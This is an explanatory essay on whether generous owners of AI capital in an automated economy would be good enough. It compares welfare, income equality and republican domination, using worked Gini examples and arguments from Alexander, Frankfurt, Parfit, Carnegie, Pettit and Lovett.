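# Benevolent AI elites: what charity does for welfare, equality and domination

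## Welfare, equality and domination as separate measures

A benevolent oligarchy is a society in which a few people hold economic or political control and use it kindly. Arguments about benevolent power long concerned slaveholders, kings and husbands, and now also concern the owners of artificial intelligence. If machines come to do most of the work people are now paid to do, most income will go to the machines' owners, who may be few. If they are generous, their giving could end poverty but still leave everyone else living on whatever the owners decide to give.

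People disagree about whether anything would be wrong with that, and if so, what. Some think a world without poverty is good enough, whoever pays for it. Others draw on the republican tradition in philosophy and reply that people with a master are dominated even if the master is kind. Philosophers of social equality worry that charity keeps its recipients in a lower social position, and some economists would rather give people rights over the capital itself. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "equality", which can refer to income, social standing or power.

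### What the words mean

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person", and theories differ on whether that consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods. Economists usually approximate welfare by income, health and length of life. Income is an imprecise measure, since a sick person may need far more money than a healthy one to live equally well. Deprivation is a narrower idea that means having fewer resources than a decent life requires. A gift that makes people less deprived without changing the power others hold over them is harm reduction.

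Distributive equality is equality in how much people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) contrasts it with relational equality, in which people treat one another as equals and nobody ranks above anybody else. People can have equal amounts without relating as equals. In one of the entry's examples, staff in a care home talk to an old woman as if she were a child, praising her little dress and threatening to withhold dessert. Even if she has as much money as they do and doesn't notice the disrespect, on the relational view they have wronged her by treating an equal as an inferior.

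*Digital Domination* (2025) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican definition of domination, under which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other is in a position to make. On this view, having the power to interfere is enough, even if it is never used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that a slaveholder who leaves the people he enslaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Such power is arbitrary, meaning that the people subject to it cannot check it, contest it or hold it to rules.

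Domination and relational inequality overlap, and some egalitarians treat unchecked power as the core problem with hierarchy. The two are still worth separating, because a snobbish neighbour can look down on you without having any power over you. It is less clear whether domination can exist without inequality, with two people of equal power dominating each other. Many philosophers think of domination as an unjust inequality of power, and MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, asks whether it has to be one.

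The three measures are still causally linked. Very poor people are easier to dominate, and very rich people are better placed to dominate them, which is why relational egalitarians also care about money. But we cannot infer from a change in one measure alone how the others have changed, as a small example shows.

### A society of one hundred

Take a society of 100 people with a total yearly income of 10,000. One owner receives 9,010. The other 99 receive 10 each.

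The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) describes it as the expected gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. Here the average is 100. A random pair (allowing the same person to be picked twice) contains the owner and somebody else 1.98% of the time, with a gap of 9,000. Otherwise the gap is zero. The expected gap is therefore 178.2, and dividing by 200 gives a Gini of 0.891.

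Now the owner gives away 10% of this income, 901 in all, in equal parts to the other 99, who each get about 9.1 more. The second column below shows the result. The third column has the same sums, but the 99 receive the money as an entitlement, a benefit they have an enforceable right to claim. In the last column, the owner gives away almost everything, again as a gift.

| | Before | Gift of 10% | Same sum, by right | Gift of 98.9% |
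|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each of the 99 | 10 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 100 |
| Owner's income | 9,010 | 8,109 | 8,109 | 100 |
| Owner's share of the total | 90.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0 |
| Who can end the payment | no payment | the owner, at will | lawmakers, by changing the law | the owner, at will |

The 10% gift does a lot for welfare, nearly doubling the income of 99 people at the cost of a tenth of one very large fortune. If a decent life in this society requires an income of 15, the gift ends deprivation. If it requires 30, all 99 remain deprived, though much less badly. Anyone who cares only about how well people's lives go should be pleased either way.

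It does a little for distributive equality as well. The owner used to have 901 times as much as anyone else and now has about 425 times as much. That is still an enormous gap. The highest income Gini on record for any country in any year is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014, according to Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on AI and inequality by an economist and a podcast host. To bring the society of one hundred down to that level the owner would have to give away about 29% of the income. (The Gini is not very sensitive to changes at the very top of a distribution, so it is sensible to look at the top share as well. With only two levels of income the two measures carry the same information: the Gini here is always the owner's share minus 0.01.)

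Gifts can reduce income inequality, and a large enough gift can eliminate it, so the claim that benevolence improves welfare but not equality is false for income. The claim does hold for standing and control. In the last column, everyone has 100 and the Gini is zero, but 99 people owe nine-tenths of their income to a decision that the owner can reverse tomorrow. Reversing it would return them to the first column. They therefore have good reason to keep the owner happy, even if the owner never asks for anything in return.

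When the 19.1 comes by right, the incomes and the Gini match those in the adjacent column. But a recipient whose payment fails to arrive can go to court, and one who campaigns against the owner's interests does not put the money at risk. Welfare might also be somewhat higher, because people can plan around an income they can rely on. The strength of the right depends on the courts and politics behind it. Lawmakers could repeal it, and if nobody can hold them to account, the 99 are subject to the lawmakers' power instead of the owner's. Where elections and courts work, though, ending the payment takes a public process in which the recipients have a say, whereas the owner could end a charitable payment just by changing his mind.

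The measures can diverge in other ways. A tenfold rise in everyone's income makes the poor far better off but leaves the Gini at 0.891. If the owner's income falls to 10 instead, the Gini drops to zero, but nobody is helped. And if the 99 earn their original 10 from their own land and decline the gift, they stay poor but avoid relying on the owner for nearly half of what they live on.

The gift also doesn't change who owns whatever produces the owner's 9,010, and a legal right to payments can leave that unchanged too. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model of households, firms and a government to compare taxes in an economy that is automating. With no redistribution, the Gini for wealth settled at about 0.63. An income tax that paid for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular unconditional payment to everyone, left it close to that level, while taxes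 on wealth itself brought it down to about 0.15. These numbers depend heavily on how the model works, and the paper presents them as conditional results, not forecasts. But the underlying point is almost a matter of accounting, since money that people receive and spend does not change who owns the machines. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) accordingly ranks ways of sharing wealth by how much control over capital they give to ordinary people. Philanthropy ranks last because it gives them none, and UBI ranks just above it because voters keep some say over the government that pays.

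### Why AI might concentrate income

No country has one person receiving 90% of the income, largely because most income is still pay for work, and the ability to work is spread widely. Everyone has exactly one brain, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes, but there is no limit to how much capital one person can accumulate or inherit. Capital here means everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, has historically stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries. As long as it stays in that range, there is a limit to how unequal even very concentrated ownership of capital can make incomes.

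The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. They argue that capital accumulation has limited itself so far because capital needs labour to be productive. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less, while labour becomes relatively scarce and earns more. In an invented example, 100 machines earn 1 each, so their owners receive 100. If the number of machines doubles and labour is the bottleneck, each machine might earn only 0.4, leaving the owners with 80. Accumulation by the rich would then have raised wages and cut the owners' total income.

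It fails if the machines no longer need the hands. Suppose the second hundred machines can run themselves and earnings slip only to 0.9 each. The owners now receive 180, and they have every reason to build more. Growiec and colleagues express the switch in a formula for the total thinking work *S* available to an economy, made up of human work *H* and AI:

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

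The weight β sets how much each ingredient counts, and ω sets how easily one replaces the other. When ω is below zero, AI is a tool, and *S* shrinks towards nothing as human work does, no matter how much AI there is. When ω is between zero and one, *S* keeps growing with AI even if human work vanishes. The scarce ingredient is then hardware, meaning the computing power AI runs on and the robots it operates, and Growiec and colleagues expect hardware's share of income to climb towards 100%.

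At that point, income is distributed in the same way as capital. The US Gini is currently 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all wealth were equally useful in an automated economy, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect even greater inequality, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help build or run robots. Company shares should gain instead, and the Gini for publicly traded shares is above 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares, and the bottom half own 1%. Ownership of private AI start-ups is even more concentrated.

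Trammell and Patel therefore give an illustrative Gini of 0.95 for income after full automation, which is more unequal than the society of one hundred before its gift. The figure assumes that everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no sudden loss of wealth, saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return. Trammell and Patel doubt the last two assumptions, and if the rich go on saving more and earning higher returns, inequality keeps rising past 0.95. They use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and their wages might be very high in absolute terms.

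In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise but argues that it need not approach 100%. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or the return on capital must stay high enough indefinitely to reward saving, however much capital exists. Scarce land could break the second condition. So could AI progress, since a chip that is obsolete in two years has to earn back its cost quickly. The capital share might rise to 60% or 70% and stop. That seems a fair objection to 0.95 as a forecast, but even a rise of that size would put a much larger part of national income out of reach for the 42% of Americans who own no shares.

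A falling labour share does not have to make workers poorer. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would lower it again but raise average wages, while widening inequality and cutting pay in some sectors. Average welfare could therefore rise while distributive equality fell, even before any charitable giving.

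Power is a separate matter from welfare and equality. An owner who needs workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and willing to turn up, and workers who can strike can check the owner's power without relying on the owner's kindness. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that if capable AI and robots ended this mutual dependence, elites would have little reason to support public education or a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for. Even a mild version would make people depend more on owners' goodwill than they do now.

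Trammell and Patel think a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, assuming that the rich "do not become unprecedentedly philanthropic". If the rich did, and gave generously from their income, the income Gini could stay well below 0.95. But they would still own the capital and decide whether to keep giving.

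## The case that generous owners would be good enough

Some people think that arrangement would be fine, because in a rich enough economy the owners could keep everyone comfortable by giving away very little. The writer Scott Alexander made this case in January 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He was replying to a claim then popular in Silicon Valley, that people had only a few years left to get rich before AI made labour worthless and trapped everybody without capital in a "permanent underclass". Alexander noticed that the people repeating this were mostly well off already. He argued that futures in which a few oligarchs own everything occupy a narrow range between extinction and plenty for all, and that his readers would be all right even in those futures. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth,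 so Alexander described their worst case as "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

The moon argument annoyed many readers, and Alexander, deciding he had got the tone wrong, restated it soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If AI never replaces human labour, there will be no permanent underclass, at least not for that reason. If it does, the economy might grow 100-fold, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, or a million-fold, which he associates with colonising the solar system. Anyone with $25,000 in the stock market now would have $2.5 million after 100-fold growth. To keep people with no savings as well off as they are today, others would need to give them 1% of all wealth after 100-fold growth, or 0.0001% after million-fold growth. Alexander expects this to happen because Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and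 many people getting rich from AI say they want to give.

He was answering a fear of personal poverty, and it would be unfair to read him as an admirer of oligarchs. The same post lists coups by AI executives and "techno-oligarchy by a tiny number of people" among serious concerns that he wants people to fight. He sees these concerns as being about democracy, freedom and the meaning of life more than about personal wealth. In *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), he gave "oligarchy or extinction" as the likely result of an uncontrolled race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But someone who thinks a benevolent oligarchy would be good enough can use his arithmetic without sharing his worries.

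### Checking the sums

If total income grows *G*-fold, today's total is 1/*G* of the new one, or 1% after 100-fold growth and 0.0001% after million-fold growth. That share covers everyone's present income, including that of owners who need no help, so if anything it overstates what charity would cost.

Alexander compares a share of wealth with shares of income, which are different things. A one-off gift of 1% of all capital yields 1% of all income each year only if capital earns all the income and the recipients never sell their share. Full automation would meet the first condition. If capital's share of income instead stopped at 60% or 70%, as Albrecht suggests it might, the same gift would yield 0.6% or 0.7% of income, though people would still earn wages. It is simplest to treat the 1% as a yearly transfer out of income, which is also how charity and government spending work now.

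The table extends his calculation to smaller amounts of growth and adds a complication about land.

| Growth in total income | Share needed to match everyone's present income | Share needed if land takes a tenth of spending | What 2% would supply, compared with today's total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 55% | 0.04 times |
| 10-fold | 10% | 19% | 0.2 times |
| 100-fold | 1% | 10.9% | 2 times |
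| Million-fold | 0.0001% | just over 10% | 20,000 times |

The first row is worrying because if AI wiped out wages when the economy had only doubled, keeping everybody at their present income would take about half of everything produced. Charity at its current 2% would not be enough until the economy had grown 50-fold. Charity and government together, at 27%, would be enough before it had grown fourfold, provided that the money went to the people who needed it. Much of it now doesn't. American charity, for example, includes a great deal of giving to churches and universities. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries to be automated "may have a very bad time", that there could be very many of them, and that it could last longer than their savings. He resists calling them a permanent underclass because their suffering would be temporary. That is true of the group, but a family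 that loses its house in the third year may never get back what it lost, even if the economy is growing fast by the tenth.

Land is awkward because nobody can make more of it. Alexander made this point himself about a year earlier, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where he expected land on Earth and authentic old artefacts to balloon in value as humanity spread through space. Suppose people spend a fraction *a* of their income on land, and rents rise in step with total income. The share of income needed to keep everyone where they are is then

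$$s = \frac{1-a}{G} + a$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, but the second stays constant. If *a* were a tenth, a figure chosen only for illustration, the owners would always have to give away at least 10% of all income, however rich the world became. Governments already redistribute more than that, but 10% is five times the share of income that Americans give to charity. People could avoid the problem by moving somewhere land is cheap, but whether they would then be "as well off" depends on how much they mind leaving a place like London.

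The answer also depends on who is counted. Alexander's earlier essay imagines a population, a thousand years on, of 8 billion people born before the AI transition and 92 billion born after it. With 12.5 times as many people to support, the 1% becomes 12.5%. After million-fold growth the extra people hardly matter, unless artificial wombs and robot nannies let people have thousands of children each. In that case, he thinks somebody would have to limit how many children can claim a payment. The people without capital might also be mostly the young. In his example, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000, and the economy's first years bring 1,000-fold returns. A person who invests half of one year's payment has $25 million a year later, while those who arrive after the boom have nothing comparable.

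Providing for foreigners is the more immediate problem. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If the American economy alone grew 100-fold, matching the present income of everyone abroad would take about 3% of American income. That is three times Alexander's target and more than Americans now give to all causes combined. Most of what Americans redistribute now goes to other Americans.

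Rudolf Laine did count the whole world in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay from the end of 2024 and one of those behind the underclass slogan. He asked what would happen if American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on people in other countries, and found that after that wealth had doubled 16 times, or grown roughly 70,000-fold, the 1% could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. His arithmetic is right. Half a million dollars for each of 8 billion people is $4,000 trillion, so the billionaires would need $400,000 trillion. That is about $6 trillion doubled 16 times, and they had close to $6 trillion when he wrote. The doublings would take 16 years at one a year, or eight years at one every six months. Laine measures them in purchasing power over things people need, so a rise in the price of AI shares alone wouldn't count.

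Laine was not reassured by his own result. He agreed that strong enough AI is "not a risk about insufficient material comfort", though he added that the transition might strip much of the world's population of power and leave them poor. He was upset by the thought of a society in which nobody without capital could ever change anything again.

All these sums assume that the owners still own something. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it is unimaginative to assume that property law will survive superintelligence and that OpenAI shares will one day trade for moons. If property law doesn't survive, the owners will have nothing to give. Many rival schemes would also fail, since a legal right to a dividend needs working law too. If property does survive and growth goes well past 50-fold, the sums seem sound for anything machines can produce in bulk.

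### Why having enough might be all that matters

Generosity that costs the owners little is good enough only if people have no further complaint once they are comfortable. In 1987 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued for something close to this, which he called the doctrine of sufficiency. If everyone had enough money, he wrote, it would be "of no moral consequence" whether some had more than others. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to live, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, so it is better to give five units each to eight people and save them.

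Frankfurt meant much more than survival by "enough". According to a review of his later book *On Inequality*, people have enough when they could reasonably be content with the lives their resources allow. He also thought that watching what others have distracts people from working out what they need. Alexander makes fun of the same habit by imagining someone fretting over a neighbour's "20% bigger moon". In the society of one hundred, the owner's gift raised the other 99 people from 10 each to 19.1. If 15 is enough for a satisfying life, Frankfurt has no objection to the owner keeping the remaining 8,109.

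But he would not have accepted everything this implies about AI owners. According to the same review, he did not oppose policies that reduce inequality, and he insisted that his arguments had no political implications. He was arguing against the belief that equality is valuable for its own sake. Someone can agree with him and still object to a gap in wealth because of what it does to people. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, thinks evidence of such harm is a good reason to revisit his belief in "the moral innocence of economic inequality". She cites a warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that rising inequality endangers growth and stability and makes it harder to move up in life. But a recent meta-analysis in *Nature* found that economic inequality is not associated with poor well-being or mental health. Even if envy does little damage, a gap in wealth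 could still do harm through politics.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different reason for caring about the poor without caring about the gap between rich and poor. In his 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?", he described the Priority View, on which "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He compared the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. In the same way, a poor person's claim to help depends on how badly that person's life is going, whatever anyone else has. Parfit pointed out that this view avoids an objection to egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, then ruining the rich without helping the poor makes the world better in one respect, and he thought many people would find that hard to believe.

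Frankfurt and Parfit both make a large gap less troubling, but they disagree about when the owner may stop giving. Frankfurt's owner can stop at 15. On the Priority View, a second gift of 901 would still help the 99 more than it would harm the owner, and so would a third. Unless giving that much shrank the economy, the owner should continue until everyone had about 100. After the million-fold growth Alexander has in mind, giving away 0.0001% would keep everyone at today's standard, while giving 1% would make them 10,000 times richer and still leave the owners with 99%. A prioritarian would want a very good reason for withholding the 1%, though there might be one if people that rich have already bought everything that improves their lives. So the Priority View can approve of benevolent owners, but only if they give much more than Alexander's numbers require.

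Neither philosopher explains why the owners should decide where the money goes. Andrew Carnegie, who made his fortune in steel, did so in his 1889 essay "Wealth", better known as "The Gospel of Wealth". He accepted that industrial competition concentrates wealth in a few hands, and held that everyone gains from the cheap goods it produces: "The poor enjoy what the rich could not before afford." He thought a rich man should live modestly, provide moderately for his dependants and treat the rest as a trust fund to spend for the community in his own lifetime. Carnegie believed that a man with the talent to make a fortune would also spend it well, and could do for the poor "better than they would or could do for themselves", so he favoured libraries over handouts. He thought the same money split into small sums would mostly be wasted, and guessed that $950 of every $1,000 given to charity was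 badly spent. He recommended heavy estate taxes for anyone who kept a fortune until death.

Carnegie asks far more of the rich than Alexander's calculation does. An owner who keeps 99% of his wealth for himself falls well short of Carnegie's ideal, which is nearer to the owner who gives away 98.9%. The argument from talent also looks weaker in an automated economy. Alexander's earlier essay considers the prospect that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, and if AI can advise on investments, it can presumably also advise on charitable projects such as libraries. The word "trustee" is also misleading, because beneficiaries can take an ordinary trustee to court but could not do the same to Carnegie's owner.

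### An underclass that is rich by today's standards

The most detailed picture of a future in which everyone has plenty and a few have vastly more is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the economy still roughly doubles every year. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, after which Alexander's method would call for a transfer of 0.5%. The American government in the scenario gives much more. Alexander's introduction to the scenario describes a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035, after adjustment for a steep fall in prices.

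The epilogue describes who gets the rest of the universe. Alexander says the team moved this material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions weird. Everyone alive receives a claim to a share of space, worth on average about a ten-billionth of everything humanity could ever reach, and may sell it. Rules forbid slavery and torture. People who were rich on Earth buy other people's galaxies, so the inequality from before the transition becomes permanent inequality in ownership of the cosmos. Everyone else is poorer forever, though very rich by the standards of 2026, and the epilogue treats this as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future.

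One commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that people would sell on that scale, because the claims would be so valuable that all the money on Earth could buy out only a small minority of holders. That seems right if people know what their claims are worth, so the concentration could be milder than in the epilogue.

People in this world receive the dividend and the claims by right, so nobody lives on charity. The epilogue is therefore a useful test of sufficiency, because it separates the size of the gap from dependence on a giver. If a permanent gap is unacceptable even here, it can hardly be acceptable when poorer people also depend on gifts.

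A critic of the epilogue argued in July 2026 that it is unacceptable even here. More luxury soon adds little to a life, as with a tenth bathroom, but extra years of life may keep their value. In the very long run, staying alive takes usable energy, whether for a body or a mind running on a computer, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. If so, the owner of one galaxy will die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand, because of how much money people happened to have in the decade when AI arrived. The critic would rather forbid people to sell their shares, but admits that the poorer owner would still live for an extremely long time.

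This is a good objection to sufficiency, because sufficiency works best for things people can get enough of. A commenter on Laine's essay similarly distinguished material comfort, which takes little money, from aims that always benefit from more resources. The objection treats lifespan as one of those aims rather than as a part of comfort. Frankfurt could reply that 100 billion years would satisfy anyone. It might, but a healthy person about to die at that age could reasonably disagree if their neighbours had trillions of years left.

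The objection to an unequal split is weaker against a view that looks only at total welfare. If each galaxy supports one person for a fixed number of years, two people with 1,001 galaxies between them will live the same total number of years however they divide them. If one has 1,000 galaxies and the other has one, switching to an equal split would make the shorter life about 500 times longer and cut the longer one roughly in half. Someone who objects to the unequal split has to claim that years matter more when they go to the person with fewer of them. The Priority View implies this, so it supports the objection here.

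It's hard to say how much weight any of this deserves, because it rests on guesses about physics, minds that last for billions of years, and whether anyone could enforce a title to a distant galaxy. Alexander's earlier essay suggests that rich and poor might settle on different worlds and never meet. That would spare people some painful comparisons but wouldn't make the shorter lives any longer.

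The critic's second argument is that as a society gets richer, old causes of death disappear and new ones become a matter of money. Poor people in rich countries seldom die of famine or plague now, but some still die because they are homeless or can't pay for an existing treatment. Alexander's 1% would buy today's standard of living, with today's life expectancy. If ageing became curable, a person kept at the standard of 2026 would die of something that no longer killed their neighbours, and few people would call that enough.

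Owners could fix this by giving more. Giving everyone ten times today's income would cost 10% of total income after 100-fold growth and 0.001% after million-fold growth, and treatments are often cheap to make once discovered. So generous owners could still be good enough, as long as "enough" means enough by the standards of the time. They would have to keep giving more as those standards rise, and if they are free to withhold the money, they also decide whether to include the cure for ageing.

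## A kind master is still a master: the republican view

Republicans object to the owners being free to withhold the money, even if they never do. ("Republican" here refers to a tradition that runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the American founders, not to the American party.) In this tradition, being free means having no master. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed this idea into a modern theory in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), and his best-known example is the slave of a kindly master.

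A kind master has a legal right to whip his slaves but lets them spend their days much as they like. Many people think of freedom as non-interference, a view that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. On this view, you are free as long as nobody gets in your way, so these slaves are largely free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the view also implies, more oddly, that they are freer than a cruel master's slaves, and that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods. His life certainly goes better, but republicans think it is a mistake to call him free, because everything he does still depends on his master continuing to allow it. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

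Republicans reason the same way about governments. Britain governed its American colonies lightly, but Joseph Priestley, an English radical, argued in 1769 that if Britain had the power to make the colonists pay one penny, it also had the power to take their last one. Similarly, an AI owner who can stop one payment at will can stop all of them.

### Doors and doorkeepers

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says you interfere with a choice if you remove an option, penalize it, mislead the chooser about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The power to interfere at will, or nearly so, is enough for domination. An employer who could fire people for their politics therefore dominates them throughout an election campaign, even if he lets them speak freely.

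*The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) compares this view with two others, using Berlin's metaphor of options as doors. Suppose a woman living on an AI owner's payments can either keep quiet about politics or campaign for a tax on data centres, and she prefers to keep quiet. According to the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, she is free if the door she pushes on is open, so it doesn't matter that the owner would cut her off for campaigning. Berlin thinks both doors must be open. Pettit adds that no doorkeeper must be able to close either of them at will.

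If the owner is in fact friendly, the three philosophers disagree about where the chance of interference has to be low:

| | If the owner stays friendly | If the owner turns hostile |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps quiet | Hobbes, Berlin and Pettit | Pettit |
| She campaigns | Berlin and Pettit | Pettit |

For Pettit, a choice is free only if no one else could block any of its options at will, even if the chooser wanted something different or others turned against her.

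This is a stronger condition than being unlikely to suffer interference. Write *F* for a friendly owner and *H* for a hostile one. If the woman campaigns, the overall chance that the owner cuts her off is

$$P(\text{cut off}) = P(F)\,P(\text{cut off if } F) + P(H)\,P(\text{cut off if } H)$$

In a hypothetical case, a kind owner has a 1% chance of turning hostile. He would punish a campaigner 90% of the time if he were hostile and never if he were friendly, so her risk of punishment is 0.9%. An ill-tempered owner has a 90% chance of being hostile, but the courts protect her payments so well that even then he would succeed in punishing her only 1% of the time. Her risk is again 0.9%.

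Anyone who cares only about how likely interference is should be indifferent between the two. Pettit accepts that the probability of interference is a reason to worry, and here it is equal. He thinks the woman with the kind owner has a further complaint, which is that she is in his power. (Some critics reply that a power nobody uses does no wrong.)

### Why flattery doesn't make anyone free

Pettit's argument for ruling out doorkeepers extends one that Berlin made against Hobbes. If freedom required only that the door you prefer be open, a prisoner could become free by learning to love prison. Berlin found this absurd and concluded that freedom also depends on whether the other doors are open.

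Now suppose that freedom requires every door to be open but allows doorkeepers. If a hostile doorkeeper closes one door and you flatter him until he opens it, you have freed yourself by Berlin's standard. Pettit finds this just as absurd, because nobody becomes free through flattery. You have changed only the doorkeeper's mood, and you may have to keep flattering him to maintain it. *Digital Domination* gives a domestic example, in which someone heaps praise on a belligerent partner to avoid the partner's temper, and there might be no outbursts for years.

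A defender of Berlin could accept the conclusion Pettit finds absurd. Someone who talks a guard into unlocking a gate can walk through it, and is in one ordinary sense freer than before. But it would be strange to say that people who have to flatter their rulers, and are good at it, have as much political liberty as people who don't have to.

Republicans therefore have limited interest in making masters nicer. They aim to make the master "less of a master", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Persuading AI founders to sign giving pledges is closer to writing one of the medieval and Renaissance handbooks, known as mirrors for princes, on how to be a good ruler. It could do a great deal of good, but the founders would still have power over other people's choices.

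A master can't stop being one by resolving to behave well, either. Pettit uses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* to show that someone can hold power over another person without wanting it. Torvald has power over his wife Nora whatever he feels about her. A generous AI owner may sincerely promise never to cut anyone off, but he could still break the promise. To stop being a master, he would have to give up the power, for example by irrevocably signing the assets over to a body that the recipients control.

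### Does withholding a gift count as interference?

Calling the owner a doorkeeper may seem odd, since he didn't make anyone poor, and if he stops giving, people are back where they would have been without him. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, holds that offering someone a reward doesn't reduce their freedom, since they can turn it down. He also accepts, in *Domination and Subordination*, that people may defer to someone simply because they want his patronage, and that this is different from being in his power.

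Whether the gift lets the owner dominate people seems to depend crucially on whether they need the money. Pettit argues that those who are homeless, hungry or in urgent medical need may have to depend on other people's "philanthropic or exploitative offers", which exposes them to domination. In the society of one hundred after the 10% gift, suppose a decent life costs 8 and people have 10 without the owner's help. The gift then pays for extras, and a recipient who flatters the owner is seeking something she could do without. If a decent life costs 15, she needs the gift, and the owner can make it conditional on anything else she does. She might then be able to campaign for the tax only by giving up money she needs. Withdrawing the gift only stops a payment, but so does firing an employee, and Pettit has no doubt that employers can dominate.

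The republican complaint is therefore strongest when charity pays for necessities, and weaker when recipients have enough of their own to fall back on. In a fully automated economy, most people might have no wages. Pettit thinks the state should step in well before then. His examples of people who need welfare laws include those whose hard-earned skills a new technology has made redundant. Part of his reason is that, without such laws, others could exploit their plight to get them to accept contracts that would give them a master.

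### The eyeball test

Nobody can be completely safe from interference, so Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" to decide how much protection is enough. People have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least none that comes from somebody's power to interfere. They need this security across the basic liberties, which for Pettit include freedom of speech, religion, association and movement, and freedom to own property and change jobs.

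The test is about what people have reason to feel, not what they actually feel. A timid person with secure rights passes even if he trembles whenever the owner walks in, while someone at the owner's mercy fails even if she is defiant or has no idea that he could ruin her. So even if recipients of AI charity said in a survey that they felt relaxed about their benefactor, he might still dominate them.

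The test also doesn't require equal wealth. Pettit doesn't mind if only some people can afford chauffeurs and private planes, as long as everyone has the same secure liberty to travel. Surprisingly, in the society of one hundred, people who receive 19.1 by right may therefore pass the test while people who receive 100 as a gift fail it.

Protection doesn't always have to come from law. Pettit allows that fear of being ostracised may be enough to stop rich people using some of their powers. If everyone would shun an owner for cutting off a critic, he has less power over critics than he appears to. This protection is weaker if he also owns the media through which people would hear about it, and Pettit accepts that freedom may require limits on who controls the mass media.

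### Making a master less of a master

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, the American political theorist Frank Lovett defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over you. In his account, domination grows with the weaker party's dependence, the inequality of power, and how arbitrarily the stronger party can use that power. All three must be present, so removing any one would end the domination.

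Lovett measures dependence by how much a person would lose by leaving. A slave whose master would kill him for escaping would lose his life, while a worker with three other job offers would lose almost nothing. In the society of one hundred, someone who receives 19.1 loses 9.1 by leaving the owner, and someone who receives 100 loses 90. Generosity can therefore increase dependence by this measure, but it also lets people save more. A recipient who lives on 50 and saves 50 could manage without the owner for over a year after one year of payments.

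Rival donors would make it easier for recipients to leave any one of them. But 19th-century "labour republicans" pointed out that workers who could leave any particular boss still had to find another, because a few people owned all the land and tools. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* goes further and argues that capitalists dominate workers even when an unconditional income lets workers give up employment altogether.

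The donors might also act together. Lovett uses the term "latent team" for people who are ready to act jointly without having planned to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet and can expect the diners and staff to back anyone who throws him out. If AI owners would all refuse to support a person who campaigned to tax them, having five donors would be little better than having one.

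An imbalance of power is harder to reduce in an automated economy because the recipients have little that the owner needs. They could form a union, but they would have no labour to withdraw in a strike. They could still vote, protest and sue, and they would be in a stronger position if they owned some of the machines.

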